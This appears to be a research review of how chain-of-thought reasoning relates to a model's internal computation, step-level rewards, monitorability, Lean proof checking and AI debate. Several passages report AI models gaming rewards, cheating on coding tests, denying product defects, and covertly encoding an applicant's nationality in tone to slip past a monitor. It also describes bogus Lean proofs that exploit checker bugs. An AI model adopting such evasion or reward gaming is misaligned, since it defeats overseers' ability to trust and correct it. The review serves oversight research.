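Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, studied the internal computation of Llama-2 7B as it reasoned about invented creatures, so that it could not rely on remembered facts. In one problem, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model had to say whether Max is bright. The researchers traced which attention heads, the units that move information between positions, supplied each word of the written solution.

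Several attention heads in the second half of the model's 32 layers produced the same word in parallel. Some took it from the question, some from the steps already written, and some from the worked examples in the prompt. Heads that drew on the model's own earlier text contributed to the two steps in which it reached a new conclusion. The question was often a sufficient source when the model only had to copy a fact.

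Pan and colleagues treat this as evidence of a direct attempt at the answer alongside the written procedure, which is somewhat more than the experiment shows. A head can fetch the next word from the question without the whole problem having been solved, and the model wrote out steps in every run. Dutta and colleagues show that a stepwise answer uses several sources in parallel, but not that the model would take one of these routes in a one-pass answer. They also left out the small networks inside each layer, and their problems all followed one template.

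### Different features under the two prompts

Two studies compare one-pass and stepwise answering by breaking the model's activity into features, as in the tracing of Claude's addition. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025) gave two small models grade-school mathematics problems under a stepwise prompt and a plain one. They copied some feature values from the stepwise run into the plain run. This made the correct answer more probable in the model with 2.8 billion parameters, but it had no reliable benefit in the model with 70 million and often made results worse.

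This study recorded the model's activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any steps. Only the stepwise prompt contained worked examples, so the different features may reflect the examples rather than any reasoning. The experiment therefore can't show that a chain of thought activates different features from direct answering, although Jia and Mu cite it for that claim.

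Chen and colleagues also trained a separate dictionary of features for each prompt. The twentieth feature in one dictionary need not represent the same thing as the twentieth in the other, so it is unclear what copying a value between them does. Copying randomly chosen features often worked better than copying those that differed most between the prompts. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread widely, but the copying could also have some general effect unrelated to particular features.

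*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recorded activity inside a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as it wrote, both with its thinking section and with that section forced to stay empty. With thinking, the most active feature responded to trial-and-error language such as "Wait, let's see". Without it, the most active feature responded to mathematical formatting.

This difference may reflect only the kind of text the model was writing. In no-thinking mode the model still wrote out a solution, so neither mode produced a one-pass answer. Cheng and colleagues also used a separate dictionary for each mode, so the features would have had different numbers even if the model had worked identically in both. A single dictionary trained on both modes would allow a fairer comparison, particularly if the researchers compared points where the model was computing the same quantity.

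Yang and colleagues measured how similar each layer's activity was under their two prompts, without using dictionaries. In Qwen 7B and LLaMA 8B, the lower layers were similar and the higher ones diverged. They conclude that models retrieve knowledge in the lower layers and reason in the higher ones, but one would expect this pattern even if no reasoning took place in the higher layers. The question was the same under both prompts, and activity in the lower layers stays close to the input. The higher layers prepare the next word, which is an answer under one prompt and the start of an explanation under the other.

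### How different a "reasoning mode" is

Pan and colleagues conclude that writing steps changes more than the format of the output. They say it puts the model into a "reasoning mode", in which it uses its own text as external memory while shortcuts continue to run in parallel. Their best evidence is a set of attention heads that find the latest written step and carry its result forward, and neurons that track the current state of the problem. A one-pass run has no written steps for these heads to attend to, so at least this part of the computation must differ.

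However, most of this evidence comes from observing models as they write, without a matched one-pass run for comparison. It also doesn't show how much the two modes share at the level of individual components. A stepwise answer is a series of forward passes through the same weights, and models can reuse a component for very different tasks, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with one addition feature for sums and journal dates. A model could write "27 × 14 = 378" using the same components it would use to multiply the numbers silently, but its overall procedure would still differ because it then reads the 378 back as input.

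The studies that directly compare internals cover models with at most 8 billion parameters, while the studies of moral verdicts and refusals include some of the leading commercial models. Outside researchers can't inspect the internals of those commercial models, so they can count how often one-pass and stepwise answers disagree but can't find out why. A developer with full access could trace a few of these disagreements but would have to rely on comparing answers for the rest.

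## What training on the steps, or training them away, does to the computation

A prompt such as "think step by step" changes how a model handles one question but doesn't change its weights. Training changes the weights, so it can change how the model answers every later question, with or without written steps. It may also increase or reduce how much one-pass and stepwise answers rely on the same internal mechanisms. These effects depend largely on what the developer rewards.

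### How a developer rewards steps

Developers often use a reward model, a second language model that scores the first one's work. The first model writes many solutions, and the developers label them and train the second model to predict the labels. With outcome supervision, the label comes from the final answer, and if the answer is right, every step in the solution counts as good. With process supervision, each step gets its own label. In the first experiments, people marked the first serious mistake in each solution, and only the steps before it counted as correct.

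The reward model can then choose among finished solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{t} p(\text{step } t \text{ is correct})$$

Three steps with probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40 give a score of 0.37, so one doubtful step is enough to sink a solution.

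A reward model can also help train the model that writes the solutions. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had their model propose 96 versions of the next step, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and repeated this until the model reached an answer. They then trained the model to imitate the resulting solutions.

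### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of feedback on steps and feedback on final answers in a language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. They counted wrong final answers and had people look for wrong steps in solutions whose final answer was right. One problem asks how many face masks someone uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained only on final answers wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reached the correct answer, 12.

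| Training | How the researchers picked a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reward for steps | Step-level reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
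| Imitation, then reward for final answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |

The first two rows have similar rates of wrong answers but very different rates of wrong reasoning. Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome feedback is enough if only the answer matters, but that getting sound steps requires either process feedback or a reward model that imitates it.

The last row complicates this, because a model that had first learned from human solutions kept its reasoning errors low even when later training rewarded only final answers. The fourth row is also surprising, because that model never learned from anyone's steps apart from five worked examples in the prompt. Its reward model was trained only on labels for final answers, yet a reward model trained this way agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels 77% of the time. Learning to spot a bad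 step was probably easier than working out each answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

The figures for reasoning errors are also uncertain. The researchers checked 200 solutions per model, and the 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, or rise to 22.8% if one rater was enough.

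Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, worked on a larger scale and with harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH collection. To get the most from the labellers, they mostly showed them solutions that were wrong but that the current reward model had rated highly. When the finished step-level reward model chose among many solutions from a version of GPT-4, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it was right on 72.9% of questions when choosing among 100 solutions, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

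The comparison was unfair because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large step-level model to label identical data for smaller ones, and step labels still gave better results. They described process supervision as having a "negative alignment tax" because the safer method also performed better. But they never trained the model that wrote the solutions on these rewards, so their result shows that step labels help in choosing a good solution but doesn't show how training on such labels affects a model that writes them.

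### Why some developers dropped step-level reward

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, tried step-level reward early in its work on the reasoning model R1 and gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, lists the reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and so is judging whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned judge also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model scores well without doing the task well, and developers have to keep retraining the judge. DeepSeek instead used fixed rules that check the final answer and the format. Its earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommended such rules wherever possible because they are hard to exploit.

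Other researchers ran into the same problems. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), the field has no principled way to tell where one thought ends and the next begins. Most systems split the text at line breaks, and may penalise a valid step because it was split in an awkward place.

*Stop Summation* (2025) documents what models did to earn step rewards. When the reward for a solution was the sum over its steps, a model wrote more and more "thinking" steps and fewer steps that solved anything. Under a scheme that favoured fewer steps, it put everything into one enormous step. In a third case, it wrote "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday" instead of solving the problem. Adding a check of the final answer helped. This collapse may not be inevitable, since Uesato and colleagues trained on step rewards without it, though only for a few rounds on one set of easy problems.

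*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes work that extends process supervision to agents, where researchers can't tell directly whether a single action was correct and have to estimate it from what happens later. *LeanPRM* (2026) replaces human step labels with labels produced by the proof checker Lean, then trains a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language. Step-level checks suit open-ended proofs because many of them have no final number that a simple rule could compare with a reference.

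### What a step reward pays for

Training might reward steps that look right, steps that are right, or steps that the model uses. Human labels mainly reward steps that look right. Lightman and colleagues asked labellers whether a step was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and whether it made progress. A careful labeller will usually reject a false step, but a false step that fools the labeller gets the same reward as a true one. Labels from Lean come closer to rewarding correctness, although a verifier trained on them can still make mistakes.

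A cheaper method has the model continue from a given step many times and scores the step by how often the model reaches the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that this score measures the chance of later success, not whether the step is correct. In Jia and Mu's corruption tests, Gemma-2-9B recovered from 96% of the errors inserted into its work on grade-school problems, so this method would give many of those wrong steps a high score.

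None of these labels shows whether the model uses the step. If a model guesses that the digits of 27 × 14 sum to 18 and also writes out correct working, a person, Lean and the sampling method would all label the steps correct. Training on those labels would make the model more likely to write such steps, but it wouldn't discourage the guessing. Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning need not represent the model's internal reasoning.

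Process supervision could shape the computation indirectly. A model that reliably writes correct intermediate results has better results to work from, and on problems too long for one pass, a reward for right answers would favour using them. The effect would therefore be most likely on hard problems and least likely on easy ones. The experiments by Uesato and by Lightman and their colleagues didn't test this, because they never altered a step to see whether the answer changed.

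### Approving an action without crediting its consequences

Checking each step separately can also miss problems that span several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with both the immediate reward and the rewards that come later. A step can therefore pass its own check and still get most of its credit for setting up a later reward that nobody intended.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut this connection. At step $i$, ordinary training favours the action $a$ that maximises

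$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

where $s_i$ is the current situation, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, maximises only

$$r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look promising to the overseer in advance.

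One of their experiments resembles factored decomposition. A Gemini model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, and the monitor rarely flagged a problem. The model's tone conveyed the nationality. It described a Welsh teacher's ratio of debt to income as very low, but for an otherwise identical English teacher it wrote that the margin was extremely low and needed "careful consideration". When the researchers switched the nationality on an application, the decisions changed. With MONA and the same rewards, the model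 got about the best score possible without knowing the nationality, and switching the nationality did not change its decisions.

This qualifies the case for isolation. Withholding information from a run protects that run only if earlier runs have no incentive to pass it on covertly, and training all the stages for a shared result creates that incentive. The monitor's penalty didn't cause the encoding. In one training run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still encoded it. They suspect the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

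The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten text. The trained model again learned to encode nationality in the tone, because this influenced the frozen copy's decision.

MONA also doesn't prevent misbehaviour within a single step. In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. MONA removed the incentive to write tests that are too easy, but the model could still write a program that just returns the expected outputs. Each step in these language experiments was a whole reply, so MONA doesn't limit how the model reaches a decision within a reply, including whether it uses its chain of thought.

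A model trained this way may perform worse, since it won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for the models of early 2025, and they developed it for much more capable ones.

### Training that makes the text more informative

Some training seems to tie a model's written reasoning more closely to its answer, even though nothing rewards that. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer and the format and ignores the reasoning. They trained two small models on different data and ran hint tests during training. A monitor read the chain of thought and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced cases the monitor catches by the share of other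 cases it correctly clears, so guessing scores at most 0.25.

| Training data | Best score, Qwen3-4B | Best score, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and science | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Instruction following only | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| All four together | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| The first three, then instruction following | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Most of the gain came in the first 300 of 800 training steps. Greater ability did not explain it, and training on science alone lowered some scores. The results in the last row look somewhat better than they should because those models trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800.

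Xiong and colleagues do not think the models came to depend more on their reasoning. Scores rose as the models' outputs became less varied and as attention to the prompt increased from both the answer and the reasoning. More attention from the answer to the reasoning tended to go with lower scores. They warn that a model could do well on hint tests by following the prompt closely while its reasoning remains a plausible rationalisation. They also tested whether changing the conclusion at the end of the reasoning changed the answer. The results of this test mostly rose and fell with the main score for the larger model, but less consistently for the smaller one. The study is good evidence that this training can make a hint's influence easier to detect, but weak evidence that it makes the answer depend more on the written reasoning.

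*Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a more direct approach, which rewards text for being informative about the output. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for chain $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{\ell_i}\,\log\frac{p_i}{\bar{p}_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of output $i$ after its own chain, $\bar{p}_i$ is the average probability of the same output over all the chains for that prompt, and $\ell_i$ is the output's length. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain but 0.2 on average over all the chains, the logarithm is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. If every chain makes the output equally likely, it is zero. On 27 × 14, where practically every chain would lead to 18, the model could therefore earn almost nothing, whatever it wrote.

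A model could also earn this reward by developing a private code. To discourage this, the method penalises changes in what the model outputs after a given chain, so that existing text keeps its meaning. The method focuses on the least informative chains. It uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model isn't trained to fool a particular one.

The researchers tried it on models that had been trained, using other people's methods, to hide things. One cheated on programming tests, and another denied product defects to customers.

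| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat on the tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that solve the problem | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that a monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Denials of a real defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials that a monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Rewarding the programming model just for writing longer chains raised the monitor's catch rate only to 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain.

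The paper distinguishes revelation, in which a model behaves as before but its text now shows that behaviour, from replacement, in which both the text and the behaviour change. Much of the improvement was replacement. In the programming task, the model mostly learned to write chains that its earlier version would already have turned into correct programs. The training therefore made the model do something different more often, rather than only exposing the old computation.

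In both of these settings, cutting the chains short changed the output more after training than before, which suggests that the output had come to depend more on the text. On three sets of harmful requests, cutting the chains had no more effect than before training, but monitors still got better at predicting whether the answer would be safe. The model less often wrote a plan to comply that it then didn't carry out. So text can become a better predictor of an answer without having more influence on it.

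*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) rewards a model when a separate monitor can tell from its reasoning what it did. This approach is riskier because the model could learn to suit that one monitor. Penalising a model for what its reasoning reveals can make the reasoning less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this danger among several that arise in training.

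### Training the steps away

Developers can also use written steps to teach a model to do without them. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained models to write out their working. They then deleted a few tokens from the start of the working, trained the models on the shortened version, and repeated this until only the question and the answer remained. On one multiplication task, deleting 8 tokens per round of training worked better than deleting 16.

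| Task and model | Never trained on steps | Steps trained away | Writes steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 9-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Grade-school mathematics, GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| Grade-school mathematics, Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Grade-school mathematics, Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

The length of a chain of thought is a poor guide to how much the model needs it. The written working for 9-digit multiplication is about 246 tokens long, and GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, absorbed nearly all of it. The working for the word problems is only about 24 tokens, yet much larger models absorbed it only in part. Multiplication is a favourable case because $\mathrm{TC}^0$ circuits can do it, so most of the steps that people write one after another can happen in parallel. Even so, GPT-2 Small could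 not absorb all the working for 11-digit numbers.

The most direct evidence on whether the internal process resembles the written one comes from *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025), which looks inside a model trained this way. The model, a two-layer transformer, multiplies 4-digit numbers without error. The same network trained only on questions and answers got less than 1% right, and a 12-layer one trained like that did no better.

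In the training text, the working for 12 × 34 goes row by row, with 12 × 4 = 48, then 12 × 30 = 360, then the sum, 408. The network seems to go column by column. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right, and $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous column, the column total is

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}$$

For 12 × 34, the totals $\hat{c}_k$ are 8, then 6 + 4 = 10, then 3 + 1 = 4. Their last digits, read in reverse order, give 408. In the first layer, attention brings together pairs of digits and stores the result at earlier positions in the text. In the second, it collects the pairs needed for the next digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues could read $\hat{c}_k$ much more accurately from this network's activity than from that of the network that had failed to learn.

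The paper describes the stored pairs as partial products, but strictly, an attention head that attends to two digits only adds up information about them, so the multiplying probably happens in the small networks that follow. Most of this evidence comes from attention patterns and from reading values out, which is weaker than changing a stored value and checking whether the answer changes.

Bai and colleagues then trained a network that never saw written working, but gave it the extra task of predicting the running column total from its own activity. It learned to multiply perfectly. For this task, the steps helped guide training, but the network didn't need to write them down to compute the answer. This kind of help was not enough on the cups problem. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that even the difficulty of learning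 comes from writing the digits in a single line. When the digit products are laid out in a grid, each operation involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough.

Whether the trained network follows the same steps as its training text depends on the level of detail. Both multiply pairs of digits and add the results with carries, but the text groups the products by row, while the network groups them by column and handles many at once. An overseer who had read only the training text might search the network for the row totals 48 and 360 and find neither.

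## What a passed check of the steps certifies

The value of checking written steps depends on what the overseer wants to conclude. The same is true of knowing that the network multiplies column by column when its training text went row by row. The network gives the right product every time, so someone who only needs products can ignore the difference, but a developer who wants to predict how it will handle longer numbers can't.

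Suppose a model writes "27 × 14 = 378" and "3 + 7 + 8 = 18", then answers 18. A person checks both lines and finds no errors. They might draw any of four conclusions from this check, but each needs a further premise.

| Conclusion | What else has to be true | How it could fail here |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | The derivation is valid, starts from true premises and addresses the question asked | The user had asked about 27 × 15 |
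| The written derivation is valid | The checker catches every wrong step | The model wrote 387, whose digits also add up to 18, and the checker missed it |
| The derivation produced the answer | The model computed its answer from the written steps | The model guessed 18 from divisibility by 9 |
| The model will behave the same way elsewhere | The same process runs on new inputs, whether or not anyone is checking | The model answers 18 for 27 × 15 as well |

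Reading the steps more carefully can help with the first two conclusions. The overseer needs to alter the steps to test the third, and to try other inputs to test the fourth.

### Proofs checked by Lean

The first two conclusions are best supported in formal mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a fairly small program, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The result of the check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it.

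In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". According to Quanta Magazine, the proof passed a check in Lean, which gave mathematicians confidence in it. Scientific American reports that a mathematician named Buckmaster accused OpenAI of learning about his progress with a colleague and adopting their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this, though the published proof uses a similar method. The Lean check can't settle the dispute over where the method came from, because the theorem is true whichever account is right.

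A month later, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean code. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it will add more Lean proofs as it obtains them. It also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but for most of the results, outsiders know very little about how the model found the proof. They can trust a theorem that has a complete Lean proof without knowing this.

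Readers need to know which theorem Lean checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would come to light. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove, such as an extra condition that excludes the hard cases, would not come to light this way. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

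Checking the statement can take a lot of work. Another company, Axiom, produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of the important ones.

The checker also has to be sound. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. For example, the security firm Trail of Bits wrote a short, bogus proof that earned Lean's usual check marks by exploiting a mismatch between a function's logical definition and its compiled code (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Listing the proof's assumptions exposes the exploit.

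A more serious bug, in the kernel itself, became public in July. A repository contained a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel and an independent checker accepted it. Lean's developers fixed the bug within days. Their release note, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, explains that the independent checker didn't have the same bug, but that a single proof could exploit a different bug in each.

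For high-risk cases, the Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the theorem statement in a separate file, and comparator confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by several independently written kernels. The July bug got past comparator too, so even this procedure assumes that at least one kernel will reject any invalid proof. These gaps are still small compared with those in any check of ordinary prose.

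A model's Lean proof is evidence that the model can sometimes find proofs, but it is not evidence of how often the model fails, whether it took the idea from someone else, or how it would behave on another task. These limits hardly matter for mathematics, because mathematicians can check the next proof with Lean too.

### Twenty steps that each look right

Most written reasoning is in ordinary language, and a person or another model has to judge each step. If each step that passes has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of containing an error that the checker missed, the chance that at least one error remains among $n$ steps is

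$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If each step has an independent 1% chance of containing an error that the checker missed, the chance of at least one such error in 20 steps is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. With 100 steps it is 63%. To get the risk for 20 steps down to 1%, the chance for each step would have to be about 1 in 2,000. The 18% is not the chance that the answer is wrong, because some errors don't affect the answer.

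The chance that a passed step is wrong depends on how often the model makes errors as well as how often the checker misses them. Suppose a checker misses 10% of errors and never rejects a correct step. If the model gets 10% of its steps wrong, about 1.1% of the steps that pass are wrong, and a 20-step derivation that passes has a 20% chance of containing an error. If the model gets only 1% of its steps wrong, the derivation's chance of containing an error is 2%.

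Errors in different steps are often not independent. If the model misread the question, many steps may be wrong together. For a given error rate per step, this clustering lowers the chance that a derivation contains an error. If each of 20 steps has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error can be anywhere from 1%, if the steps are always all right or all wrong, to 20%, if no two errors ever occur together.

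Correlated errors matter more when an overseer relies on a second checker. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10% get past both. Two language models trained on similar data probably miss some of the same errors, just as repeated runs of o4-mini made the same wrong moves in Checkers Jumping, and those moves got more votes than the right ones.

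A passed check is also weaker evidence if the derivation was selected for passing. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, and the checker passes one wrong derivation in 100. If the developer lets the model try 100 times and keeps any derivation that passes, there is a 63% chance of keeping at least one wrong derivation. Training a model to pass the check can have a similar effect.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

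Checking every step of a very long argument is impractical, so one proposal is to have two AI systems debate. One defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims. The other challenges one subclaim as wrong, the first splits that one further, and so on until the disputed point is small enough for a human to judge. In a debate about a large change to a program, for instance, the human might only have to check which version of a library the program uses.

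This works only if the second debater can find the flaw. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can prevent that with what they called an obfuscated argument. Suppose a number $N$ is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that $N$ is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that $N$ is prime, splits the possible factors up to $\sqrt{N}$ into ten ranges, and makes a separate subclaim for each range that it contains no factor. Nine of these subclaims are true. Both debaters know that one must be false, but neither can tell which, and splitting a range further doesn't help.

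An honest argument can be just as long as a dishonest one, and a few spot checks won't tell them apart, because almost every step in the dishonest argument is also right. In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, where people debated physics questions, the dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who was sure it existed. The same problem could arise without dishonesty if a system that splits up a task accidentally picks subquestions it can't answer.

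### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the second debater no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each combination of answers to them is. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low ($a = 1$), too high ($a = -1$) or about right ($a = 0$). Apart from a factor that makes later rounds count for more, the prover's reward is

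$$a\,(z - \hat{p})$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the estimator's probability that the subclaim is true, and $z$ is 1 if the subclaim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. In the last round, human judgement determines $z$. In earlier rounds, $z$ comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so the reward tests whether the estimator is consistent.

In the prime number example, the estimator can tell that one of the ten ranges contains a factor, but not which one. It assigns a 90% probability to each range containing no factor, and 0% to all ten containing none. Suppose the prover picks a range and challenges the 90% as too low. If the prover can't tell where the factor is either, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. The estimator can therefore reject the argument without locating the error.

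The price is that some correct arguments lose too. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with an argument that is "stable", meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some small number $\rho$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of those studies would have to be flawed before the majority changed, so $\rho$ is 4. A derivation in which all 20 steps have to be right has a $\rho$ of 20, which is where the upper limit of 20% in the earlier calculation comes from. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence better than mathematical proofs, and the paper suggests requiring Lean proofs for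 mathematical subclaims.

An honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim in its own argument. By the theorem, if both conditions hold on nearly all questions, a prover trained to the game's equilibrium will answer nearly all of them correctly. The theorem doesn't guarantee a correct answer in any particular debate, so a win is only imperfect evidence that the answer is right.

The result advances the theory of debate, but it does not yet give an overseer a working method for checking a long argument. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each round, so ten subclaims give a factor of about a billion. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers as input and so can't be run. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is an open question.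 The main theorem's definition of stability also needed a correction, which the July 2026 version includes.

### True steps that leave something out

Extra information can't undo a valid step in a proof, but it can undo a reasonable step in everyday reasoning. A model might recommend a medicine because it treats the patient's condition, is cheap and has few side effects. All three points could be true and the medicine could still be dangerous because it reacts with another drug the patient takes. Someone who checks the three points one by one will find nothing wrong. Ought's judges made this kind of mistake when they accepted claims about films based on a few accurate quotations.

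To catch an omission, the checker needs the facts the model selected from and has to ask what else would matter. An independent doctor could spot missing facts about the patient, but the steps can also omit facts about the model. If it recommended the medicine because the user seemed to want it, the medical facts won't reveal that.

A model may not reveal such influences even when it needs its written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures of monitoring in cases where the model could not have reached its answer without the text. By the paper's standard, a chain of thought needs to contain only the key factors that influenced the answer, not every detail of the computation. But a model may need to write out a calculation and not the influence, much as it can use a candidate's name to choose which true reasons to write about without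 mentioning the name.

### Predicting behaviour from the text

An overseer may be able to catch misbehaviour even if the text isn't a faithful account of the computation. Suppose a model's computation has already determined that it will cheat in a programming test by the time it writes "Let's hack". Even if the phrase plays no part in the decision, a monitor that flags it will still catch the cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) similarly defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour.

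In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why OpenAI prefers this standard to faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication might leave out the fact that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is then an incomplete account of the computation, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it. They also think that full faithfulness is difficult or impossible to measure.

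Written steps can be useful for monitoring even if the model would have done something quite different internally without them. For monitoring to work, the link between steps and behaviour found in tests must also hold when the model is in use. If the steps accompany the behaviour without helping to produce it, further training could change one without the other.

OpenAI tested this link with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They are of three types:

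- *Intervention tests* change something in the model's input, such as adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell from the text that this changed the behaviour.
- *Process tests* use problems with only a few possible solution methods, which experts list in advance. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- *Outcome-property tests* look at behaviour that researchers can measure separately, such as cheating on a coding task, and ask whether the monitor can predict it.

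Xiong and colleagues used the same score in their hint tests. It multiplies the share of real cases a monitor catches by the share of other cases it clears, so a monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability, which rose early in training. However, monitorability was very low on a test of sycophancy, where a model changes its behaviour to please the user. A model can easily leave this kind of influence out of its chain of thought while writing only true statements.

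Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint meaningfully, also helped. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new chain of thought. The models' reasoning revealed more than their replies to the user did.

These results come from models up to GPT-5, so they predate GPT-6 Astra, which can do far more without written steps. OpenAI also warns that models may recognise when they are being tested, and that two training runs can't show what happens at a larger scale.

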